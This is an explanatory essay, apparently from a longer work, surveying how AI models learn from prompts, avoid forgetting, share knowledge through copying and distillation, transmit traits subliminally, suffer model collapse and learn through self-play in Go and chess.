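In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a language from a prompt. They chose Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts. A linguist had described it in a 500-page grammar, so the researchers could give the model extracts from the book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, and ask it to translate new sentences.

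The researchers scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters they shared with a correct version. Translating from English into Kalamang, the best model scored 45.8, and a person who had studied the same materials scored 57.0. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could later take in the entire book and scored 59.1. Other researchers describe the models as still falling short of the person. The two accounts may rest on different measures, because Google also had that person rate the translations, including the person's own.

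A high score doesn't show that a model learned the grammar, since the book also contains more than a thousand translated examples. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the examples from the explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model. They used a stricter score that also accounts for word order, so their figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

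| Contents of the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's examples, tidied up, with word-by-word translations | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all the improvement. Even the explanations may have helped only through the Kalamang words they mention, because scores closely followed how much of the test's vocabulary appeared in the prompt. A word list with no grammar did better than the explanations. Gemini seems to have mostly looked up words and imitated sentences.

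The book may have been part of the problem, since it was meant for linguists, not people learning the language. But Shaw and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak in and around Nigeria. They gave models a 373-page grammar and had native speakers help judge the results. Translated sentences helped most, and the grammar did not work well by itself.

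More recent models can follow grammatical rules, at least when the rules are explicit. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented pairs of languages that no model could have seen before. A rule in a pair's grammar might put the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second. The prompt contained the grammar and a sentence to translate, but no example translations. A translation counted as correct only if every word was right.

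GPT-5 got nearly everything right with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. It could also rearrange words into orders that are rare among human languages. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of entries to the several thousand a human language needs, and it also fell on sentences longer than 20 words. Its most common errors were choosing the wrong word, making one up and leaving the original untranslated. Scores based on overlap, like those in the Kalamang studies, greatly overstated how many translations were correct.

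GPT-5 can therefore do something that Gemini showed no clear sign of doing with the Kalamang book, but only on a small scale. A model that can fit a whole book in its prompt can't necessarily use all of it.

### Why deployed models don't keep what they learn

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) says that a model learns "essentially nothing" once it is in use. Developers could change this by running gradient descent on every conversation, but they have good reasons not to. Training on new material alone causes catastrophic forgetting, and users' conversations are not a balanced sample of what the model knows. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* adds that malicious users could teach a model to be racist. Most users also share a single set of weights, so one person's mistake or private information could appear in somebody else's conversation.

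Developers can instead train a new model on the old and new data together. This avoids the forgetting, but it is too slow and expensive for a small update, such as a change to an office's filing system. Cheaper methods keep the new information outside the weights or limit how much the weights change.

### Keeping information outside the weights

The simplest remedy is for a program to save the text of a conversation, or a summary of it, in a database. When the user returns, the program finds the saved text most relevant to the new question and adds it to the prompt. A model that searches the web works in much the same way, and the general method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

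Notes take little compute, and people can read, correct or delete them. But the model has to learn from them again each time, and the search has to find the right ones. Notes also work better for facts than for skills. A note can record that a customer prefers email, but it is much harder to write down how an experienced negotiator senses that a deal is about to fail.

A model with a longer context, meaning room for more text in its prompt, can keep the whole record. Transformer reports that several models can take in one to two million tokens, and that two million is about 25 novels. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour at work, eight hours a day, takes in about two million words, or roughly 2.7 million tokens, in their first six months in a job (125 working days). That is already close to what a model can hold, though it leaves out everything the person saw and did.

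The computer also has to store the numbers that attention uses for each token. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, these take up about 0.33 megabytes per token. At that rate, 2.7 million tokens would need about 0.9 terabytes, more than six times as much as the weights, and each worker's record would need its own storage. Newer designs can store much less per token, but the total still grows with the length of the record.

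### Changing the weights without losing old knowledge

Developers can add new knowledge to the weights by training on it mixed with old training data, a method known as replay. If nine out of every ten passages in a batch are old, averaging the gradients mostly cancels any change that helps with the new passages but makes the old ones harder to predict.

In this example, every new passage takes as much computing as ten. Replay also protects only what the old passages cover, so a skill missing from the sample can still disappear. Developers can reduce the computing needed by choosing old material related to the new, as McClelland and colleagues suggested, but for a large model it is hard to know in advance which knowledge is at risk.

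Another option is to leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. The most popular version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Take a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all. LoRA adds a table *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and a table *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns. The output becomes

Wx + B(Ax)

Training changes only *A* and *B*, which together have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as *W*. If the addition causes problems, developers can remove it and get the original model back exactly.

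Aycock and colleagues used LoRA to train a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the Kalamang book's example sentences. With no reference material in its prompt, the trained model scored 18.5 when translating into Kalamang. A version without this training scored 20.3 with the examples and their word-by-word translations in its prompt. The trained model scored 28.8 with the same material in its prompt, so the weights and the prompt each contributed something. The comparison isn't exact, because the version without the Kalamang training had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

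Fine-tuning doesn't always work so well. When the same researchers trained Gemini on the example sentences, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than with the alternatives they tested, which included putting the sentences in its prompt. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) used grammar books to generate extra training sentences. For Kalamang, the best of 32 settings raised the score by 8.8 points, and three-quarters of the settings beat the baseline, but the average score was still only 14.7. For Mandan, a Native American language, 84% of the settings did worse than the baseline.

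LoRA is useful for small updates, but *Transformer* says it can't handle large changes in skill. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, instead gives the model a separate memory network, whose weights change when the model reads something surprising. The main network stays frozen. This resembles the division between a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning cortex, except that the main network never learns from the memory network.

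### Whether longer contexts could be enough

AI researchers disagree about how much a model needs to learn after deployment. Some expect in-context learning to improve until models no longer need changes to their weights. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps what they learn in that time could fit in the prompt. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that developers only need to keep scaling up existing systems to get something indistinguishable from the way people learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that AI would transform society even if models never learned continually.

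In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that this won't be enough. A record that grows with every task eventually becomes too expensive to keep, and he says that people compress what they learn in a way that helps them generalise. He also thinks developers are wasting their most useful data. He estimates that they spend 30% to 50% of their computing on running models for users. A model in use is exposed to how a particular organisation works and to its own mistakes there, but none of this improves its weights. Developers also can't recreate an election or a new business in a data centre for a model to practise on.

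Patel also doubts that training on short tasks prepares models for very long ones. He cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told him that models can perform worse on contexts longer than those they trained on. GPT-5's difficulties with large grammars are also a reason for caution, because those grammars were far shorter than a million tokens. But Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 improved greatly when its software kept its reasoning and summarised the older parts. A model may therefore not need the full record if the summary keeps the important information.

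The claim that compression helps people generalise is plausible, but changing a network's weights doesn't always help it generalise. Training on nine coloured animals did not help a network to place new ones. The practised network could place them from its prompt, but only because its weights had changed over thousands of earlier tasks. It may therefore be better to store what many experiences have in common in the weights and keep the details of a new experience in the prompt.

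Evidence on working memory, and on patients who lost the hippocampus, suggests that people, like models, have fast and slow ways of holding information. Patel therefore goes too far in saying that people have no separation between weights and temporary activity. The more important difference is that what people learn quickly can gradually become permanent knowledge, a step that a deployed model lacks.

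Researchers at the AI companies have been more optimistic. In 2025, Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training without losing old knowledge, "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. Part of the disagreement may be about what would count as a solution. A model that uses good notes to remember a user's projects might satisfy most customers without learning any skill it lacked at release.

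### Observation, action and a controller

Dupoux and colleagues want a more fundamental change than better memory. Engineers now decide what a model trains on, when it switches from one kind of training to another and what counts as success. A toddler with a new toy makes such choices herself, and might shake it, watch another child play with it or listen to an adult explain it.

Their proposal has three parts. System A learns by observation, as a language model does when it predicts text. It can find general patterns in large amounts of data, but it cannot choose what to look at next and has difficulty telling causes from correlations. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens, as in reinforcement learning. It can discover new solutions, but it usually needs many attempts and a clear measure of success.

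Each system could make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can reduce a camera image to a short description of the objects in it, which gives System B far fewer possibilities to explore. A program called CURL did something like this with Atari video games, learning compact descriptions of the screen and then playing as well as a program whose designers had supplied the state of the game by hand. System B's actions can in turn produce informative data for System A, as when a child turns an object over to see the back.

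The third part, System M, is the controller. As The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* explains, it would monitor signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty to decide which data to learn from and whether to explore, practise or observe. For example, a robot that kept misjudging the weight of boxes might stop watching videos of people lifting them and start lifting some itself.

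The researchers propose designing System M through a process modeled on evolution. A simulated agent would learn for a whole lifetime with a fixed controller, and an outer process would select the controllers whose agents learned fastest and most reliably. Training on the 12,000 practice tasks was also a slow process that produced a fast learner, but here the agent's weights would keep changing throughout its life.

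The outer process might need millions of simulated lifetimes. Each would have to use very little compute, since nobody could afford to pretrain a large language model a million times, yet be realistic enough for the controller to work outside the simulation. The proposal is a high-level roadmap, so it doesn't yet show that combining the three systems would overcome catastrophic forgetting or the need for large amounts of data. A system that keeps learning would also be harder to test before release than a model with fixed weights, because it might later behave in ways that no test had covered.

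## Copying, pooling and distilling what has been learned

A model that kept learning after release could pass on what it learned far more easily than a person can, because its weights can be copied. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 is about 140 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit network connection can transfer in about two minutes. The copy therefore avoids the burden of knowledge that each new generation of people faces.

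### Mortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to develop neural networks, traces this advantage to how engineers build digital hardware. Digital chips give exactly the same result for the same calculation, so weights that work on one computer work on any other. This consistency requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing.

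Hinton considers an alternative closer to biology. A machine could compute with low-power analogue components that each behave slightly differently, and its learning procedure could fit the weights to those quirks, making them useless on any other machine. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes the same trade-off: nobody could copy such a program to millions of computers, but it might save a great deal of energy.

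Brains are mortal in this sense, because the strengths of a person's connections suit that person's neurons, and a complete list of them would not let anyone set up a second brain. A mortal machine could still teach a younger one by having it imitate the older one's outputs, but Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

Identical copies can also learn from different data and pool the results. Each copy works out how it would change its weights for its own share of the data, and then every copy applies the average change, so they stay identical. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they do this. A lecturer who speaks 150 words a minute, at roughly ten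 bits per word, conveys about 90,000 bits an hour and would have to talk without stopping for more than 1,200 years to convey a trillion.

The comparison exaggerates how much new information passes between the copies. Because they start with the same weights, any copy could work out another's update from the text that produced it. If that text is 4 million tokens long and each token is one of about 130,000 possibilities, it contains at most 17 bits per token, or 68 million bits in all, so the trillion-bit update can't contain more new information than that. Pooling saves the copies the work of studying each other's text, which for a person is most of the work of learning.

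Pooling also depends on the networks having started from the same weights. Two networks that started from different random weights may use different units for the same job, so averaging their weights would usually lose what both had learned. Developers pool changes only during training, because the copies that serve users have fixed weights and so have no changes to pool.

### What more copies cannot shorten

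Pooling is already the normal way to train a large model. Developers divide each batch of text among many copies, so more copies usually means larger batches. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch barely improves the update, so a thousand times as many copies would not learn a thousand times faster.

Suppose the gradient for one weight averages 1 over all the training text but varies between passages with a standard deviation of 100. A single passage is almost as likely to push the weight the wrong way as the right way. Averaging over *B* passages divides the standard deviation by the square root of *B*, so with 10,000 passages it falls to 1, the same size as the average gradient. Beyond that point, adding passages helps less and less, because any two random batches would produce much the same update.

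McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, call this turning point the critical batch size, *B\**. From a simplified account of gradient descent, they derived how many updates and how many examples a network needs to reach a given level of performance:

updates = minimum updates × (1 + B\*/B)

examples = minimum examples × (1 + B/B\*)

The two minimums belong to opposite extremes. Very large batches need the fewest updates, and very small ones need the fewest examples.

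| Batch size | Updates (× minimum) | Examples (× minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 B\* | 11 | 1.1 |
| B\* | 2 | 2 |
| 10 B\* | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 B\* | 1.01 | 101 |

Suppose a run takes 100 days at the critical batch size, and adding machines doesn't change the time per update. Ten times as many machines would shorten the run to 55 days and a hundred times as many to 50.5, but no number of machines would bring it below 50.

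The equations fitted most of the training runs that McCandlish and colleagues tried, on tasks from recognising images to playing video games. The critical batch size ranged from 20 examples for a simple image task to over 10 million for the game Dota 2, and it typically grew at least tenfold during a run. Early in training, nearly every example pushes the weights in the same broad direction, but later the remaining errors are smaller and more specific.

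McCandlish and colleagues also proposed a shortcut for estimating the critical batch size from how much the gradient varies between examples. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) checked these estimates against direct measurements in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took OLMo models from different points in training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did about as well as the smaller ones. The critical batch size began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The shortcut's estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude. This is evidence against the shortcut, but not necessarily against the trade-off itself.

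Starting with small batches therefore makes sense. When Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size twice while training a model with a billion weights, the model needed 43% fewer updates than in the original run and ended with a slightly lower error. Companies also increase the batch size during training. *LIBRA* (2026) reports that Llama 3's batches grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens, and MiniMax-01's from 16 million to 128 million. Even at 16 million tokens per batch, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take more than 900,000 updates, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced.

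Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, studied models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that using more text allows larger batches, but using a larger network hardly does. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports the same pattern. Merrill and colleagues cite earlier work in which the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of text. If that holds, a hundred times as much text allows batches ten times as large but requires ten times as many updates in a row.

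These limits apply to a particular way of training. McCandlish and colleagues suggest that even larger batches might be useful with methods that also account for how the gradient changes. A better method could therefore lower the minimum number of updates, though nobody knows by how much.

### Computations that have to happen in order

Some limits may apply whatever the method, but others depend on it. A person adding up 1,024 numbers alone would take 1,023 steps. With enough helpers, all the numbers could be added in pairs at the same time, leaving 512 numbers after the first round, 256 after the second and only the total after the tenth.

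Rule 110 seems to allow no such shortcut. It turns a row of cells, each 0 or 1, into a new row, and then repeats the process. A cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbour were both 0, or if it and both its neighbours were 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. Many processors can fill in the cells of one row at the same time, but there is no known way to reach the millionth row much faster than working through the rows in turn.

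Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call such problems inherently serial. They define a problem as parallel if a network can solve it with a width that grows no faster than some power of the input's length and a depth that grows no faster than some power of the length's logarithm, and as serial otherwise. Most computer scientists believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are serial in this sense, but nobody has proved it. A fast parallel method for Rule 110 would provide one for every problem that computers can solve in reasonable time, so it seems unlikely to exist.

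This affects language models because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations for each token. Writing out its reasoning lets it perform more, since each new token can build on the tokens before it. Liu and colleagues expect progress on mathematical reasoning and long series of decisions to require more sequential steps, as well as more computing in total. A thousand copies of a model can try different approaches to a proof at once, but when one step depends on another, each copy still has to have the earlier step first.

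The theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem. Many other cases may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The theory is also about solving problems rather than learning, so it doesn't establish that learning calculus from text must take a long series of updates. Where the limit applies, it sets a minimum number of steps but doesn't restrict how fast each one can be. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend building faster sequential processors as well as more parallel ones.

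### Learning from another model's outputs

Averaging weights works only between copies. To move knowledge into a model of a different size or design, developers use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). This is the slow education that Hinton describes, but a machine teacher's outputs can be much more informative than a human teacher's answers.

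Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observed that a network's wrong answers contain information about what it has learned. A picture of a BMW has little chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but it has far less chance of being mistaken for a carrot. Their method therefore trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every option. With three options, where the teacher's probabilities are *p* and the student's are *q*, the error is

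error = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃)

Ordinary training uses the same formula, with a probability of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Correct answer | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Garbage truck | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Both students have an error of 0.11 when scored against the correct answer alone, because only the probability of "BMW" counts. When scored against the teacher, student A has an error of 0.36, the lowest possible, and student B has 0.53. Gradient descent on the second error will move student B's probability from the carrot to the garbage truck. Training on the correct answer alone could not do this, because that answer contains no information about which mistakes are reasonable.

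A good teacher often gives one option a probability so high that the others are close to zero and barely affect the error. Hinton and colleagues solved this by dividing the network's scores by a number they call the temperature before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities in the table become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the student learns more from the unlikely options.

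In a test of distillation on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected a single number that made it too reluctant to answer "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability of "3" that the large network assigned to various 2s, 5s and 8s.

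In a larger experiment, they distilled ten speech-recognition networks into one. On short slices of sound, a single network trained in the usual way had an accuracy of 58.9%, the ten together had 61.1%, and the distilled network had 60.8%, so it kept more than 80% of the improvement.

### Whether distillation explains how fast developers catch up

Dwarkesh Patel cites an Epoch AI estimate that models with freely available weights are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He thinks the gap is small because progress comes mainly from data. A rival can send requests to a leading model, collect its answers and train on them. If progress came mainly from training tricks, which a rival can't collect this way, catching up should be harder.

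The mechanism is plausible because reinforcement learning can't improve a model that never finds a correct solution, and a stronger model's worked answers can help it start finding them. But text gives the student much less information than the full probabilities used in the distillation that Hinton and colleagues studied, because each answer is a single draw from those probabilities. With the three-option teacher above, a student would need about a hundred answers to see "carrot" once, while the full distribution gives its probability immediately.

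The four-month gap has other possible explanations. Training tricks spread because developers of open models publish many of them, including the batch schedules described above. Followers can also buy data from the same suppliers, hire people from the leading companies and skip approaches that are known to have failed. We would expect a short gap in any of these cases, so telling the explanations apart would require other evidence, such as a comparison of similar developers with and without access to a leader's answers.

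Distillation better explains how a model catches up with others than how it gets ahead of them. In the speech experiment, the student came close to its teachers but did not pass them. A developer can train a student further so that it overtakes its teacher, but the advantage then comes from something other than the teacher's answers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transmit things that nobody meant to teach, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose the cat. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which a student with about 7 billion weights chose the cat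 3.1% of the time before training and 91.1% afterwards. A student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher chose it 2.9% of the time.

The kind of two-weight network that showed why learning has to be gradual can also show how this could happen. Let the input (1, 1) stand for a list of numbers and (1, 0) for a question about cats. The teacher and student both start with two weights of 0.5. To make the teacher answer more favorably about cats, someone raises its first weight to 0.9. This raises its answer about cats from 0.5 to 0.9 and its answer to the list from 1.0 to 1.4. Training the student to answer 1.4 to the list raises both of its weights by 0.2, so its answer about cats rises from 0.5 to 0.7, though it has never trained on that question.

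A student that started with weights of 0.2 and 1.2 would already answer 1.4 to the list, so it would learn nothing. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for students that share the teacher's starting weights. They found no transfer between models whose starting weights were independent.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared origin makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary. They used small Pythia models whose starting weights and training order were known. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students became more likely to name the chosen animal than any student of an unbiased teacher. The median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When starting weights and training order both differed, 19% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 0.8 points, although one gained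 61.1.

Much of the signal can lie in how often the teacher produces each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

The effect may be less dangerous in practice than it sounds. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights rather than a small addition to them (LoRA). It also depended on context. One group of student models trained with a model's standard opening instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them. The effect is fragile, but it isn't purely an artefact of LoRA, because Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

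Another proposed explanation is that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that students did not pick up preferences that researchers could not induce with such a vector, including one for giraffes. Tang and colleagues saw a similar link in their models, but it disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

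### Models trained on the output of models

Repeated copying between generations can also lose knowledge, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call model collapse. They showed that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous generation's curve, the spread eventually shrinks to zero (as explained in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, 2025).

With the standard estimate from 100 samples, the variance falls by 1% per generation on average. About 37% remains after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500. Rare items are the most likely to be lost. A word that makes up one in a million words has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million. If it is absent, a later generation that learns only from that sample cannot recover it.

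Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that people don't usually throw away old text when new text appears. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection as large as the original, and the next model trained either on the new stories alone or on the originals and all the stories written since. When new stories replaced old ones, each model predicted the original kind of story less accurately than the one before. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed the same or fell. The larger collection explains only part of the difference, because models trained on equally large collections of purely machine-written stories still got worse, though more slowly.

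They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows as

1 + 1 + 1 + …

If data accumulates, the output of generation *i* is only one part in *i* of the whole, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks with the square of that share. The total is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.64. The intermediate case, in which each generation discards the old data but produces a larger amount of its own, adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … This grows slowly, but without limit.

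Keeping the original data doesn't prevent every loss. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and later generations stopped producing details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites researchers who think that accumulation only delays collapse and that each generation may need fresh human data. The dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't count it as collapse if the error levels off, even somewhat higher than it began.

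The stories in the language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so training on machine-written text need not harm a model, at least when the first generation of models writes well. Such text can improve a model if something independent checks it. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to make such data, because the model trains on the attempts a verifier accepts. The verifier adds information the model lacked, whereas a model trained on everything its predecessor wrote also learns the mistakes.

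### Generations of artificial agents

Cumulative culture adds to knowledge as well as preserving it. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this with reinforcement learning, which normally improves an agent over a single lifetime. Their agents could learn from other agents as well as from their own attempts. An agent has no incentive to surpass its predecessor if it only imitates, and has to rediscover everything if it only explores. Cook and colleagues found that knowledge built up over generations when training balanced the two.

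Cook and colleagues tested two ways for agents to accumulate learning across generations. In the first, the agents' weights stayed fixed and each generation learned within its own episode, much as a language model learns from a prompt. In the second, each generation learned through changes to its weights. The researchers compare the first to accumulating knowledge and the second to accumulating skill. Knowledge in a prompt can pass between models of different designs, but changed weights are useful only to a copy of the same model.

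The experiments show that artificial agents can produce their own ratchet, but are far from showing that a population of agents could develop anything like calculus. The agents also had an advantage over the story-writing models because each generation tested what it inherited in an environment that rewarded success. A method that no longer worked would earn less reward, giving the next generation an incentive to change it.

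## Practice in simulation, and where experiments set the pace

Each generation of those artificial agents started from what the previous one had worked out. A learner can also learn without predecessors if it can practise fast enough to rediscover what people took centuries to learn. The best-known example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play).

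### Learning Go from its rules

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture their opponent's stones. DeepMind's early AlphaGo programs first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. One of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero the following year in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started with random weights and the rules of the game, and had no human games to learn from. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe learning without human input as a long-standing ambition of AI research, because human knowledge can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable.

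AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every possible move, along with an estimate *v* of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore what might happen next. It runs many simulations from the current position, and at every step of a simulation it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + U

where *Q* is the average estimate for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to

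P / (1 + N)

where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of simulations that have already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves the network favours, but the bonus shrinks with each try, and the search turns to other moves unless the results are good. After 1,600 simulations, or about 0.4 seconds, the program picks its actual move. The more simulations tried a move, the more likely the program is to play it.

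Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the search finds that the opponent can answer the first by capturing several stones. If 400 simulations go to the first move and 1,200 to the second, the search's own probabilities are 25% and 75%. Training then changes the weights to reduce

error = (z − v)² − (π₁ ln p₁ + π₂ ln p₂ + …)

where *z* is 1 if the player went on to win and −1 if not, the π's are the search's probabilities and the *p*'s are the network's. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) In this example the second part of the error is 0.81, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search exactly.

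The second part of the error is the formula for distillation, with the search as the teacher. The search uses the student network itself, with extra time to look ahead, so when the network improves, the search also improves and gives it a better target. The first part of the error ties the training to the rules of Go, because *z* depends only on who won.

In about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself and updated its weights 700,000 times. After 36 hours, it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match in Seoul. It showed no sign of catastrophic forgetting, probably in part because every training batch mixed positions from many recent games.

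AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of learning from self-play instead of human examples. To separate the two, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on games by human experts. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master, which used much the same method as AlphaGo Zero but added human games and hand-made features, lost 89–11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days.

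AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games, but it needed 4.9 million games against itself to do so. A person who played ten games a day would take more than 1,300 years to play that many. The program took three days because it played many games at once. If a game lasts 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, playing them one after another would have taken about 12 years, so some 1,500 games must have been in progress at any time.

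### The order in which it learned

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played to capture as many stones as possible, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence over the rest of the board. It also found several of the corner sequences that professionals memorise, and later played previously unknown variations more often.

AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn the ladder, a beginners' tactic in Go. One player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, so the stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge or a friendly stone. Once people have seen the pattern, they can trace it diagonally across the board without considering other moves. Silver and colleagues report the delay without explaining it. One guess is that the network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which may make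 it hard to connect a threat in one corner with a stone in another, and that the search spreads its simulations over many moves, so it may not follow a single line far enough.

Chess has much better historical records for this comparison. AlphaZero, a later program that works the same way, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) compared how its opening moves changed over a million training steps with how human openings have changed since the fifteenth century. They measured variety by entropy, which is higher when players spread their choices more evenly. An entropy of *b* bits is equivalent to choosing at random among 2^b moves.

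| White's first move | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| People, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

People at first overwhelmingly preferred to open by advancing the king's pawn two squares and slowly came to accept alternatives, while AlphaZero narrowed its choices down. This contrast is less interesting than it looks, because a network with random weights gives all 20 legal first moves about the same probability and could hardly do anything but narrow them down. The human record also consists mostly of games by fairly expert players, and it contains only 135 games from the four centuries before 1800, according to the preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

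AlphaZero learned about the game itself in a more familiar order. The researchers trained simple statistical models that used standard chess concepts, such as how many pieces each side had or how safe its king was, to predict the network's estimate of who was winning. The number and value of the pieces became important mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. King safety and piece mobility followed, mainly from about 32,000 steps, and standard openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000. AlphaZero then refined its openings over hundreds of thousands of steps.

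Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, reached similar conclusions before he had seen the other results, by looking through games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, and lost all 100 of its games to the version from 32,000 steps. The later version still underestimated attacks on its king.

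The details could differ between training runs. For many years, people considered the Berlin defence, a third move for Black in the Ruy Lopez opening, slightly worse than the main alternative. Many now think the two are equally good. Of four runs, two settled on the Berlin about 90% of the time, and two chose the alternative almost as often. Players may have to learn piece values before good openings, because a player who doesn't know what a queen is worth can't tell which openings work. But nothing in the game seems to require them to start by rating the Berlin lower for decades.

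### Teaching grandmasters

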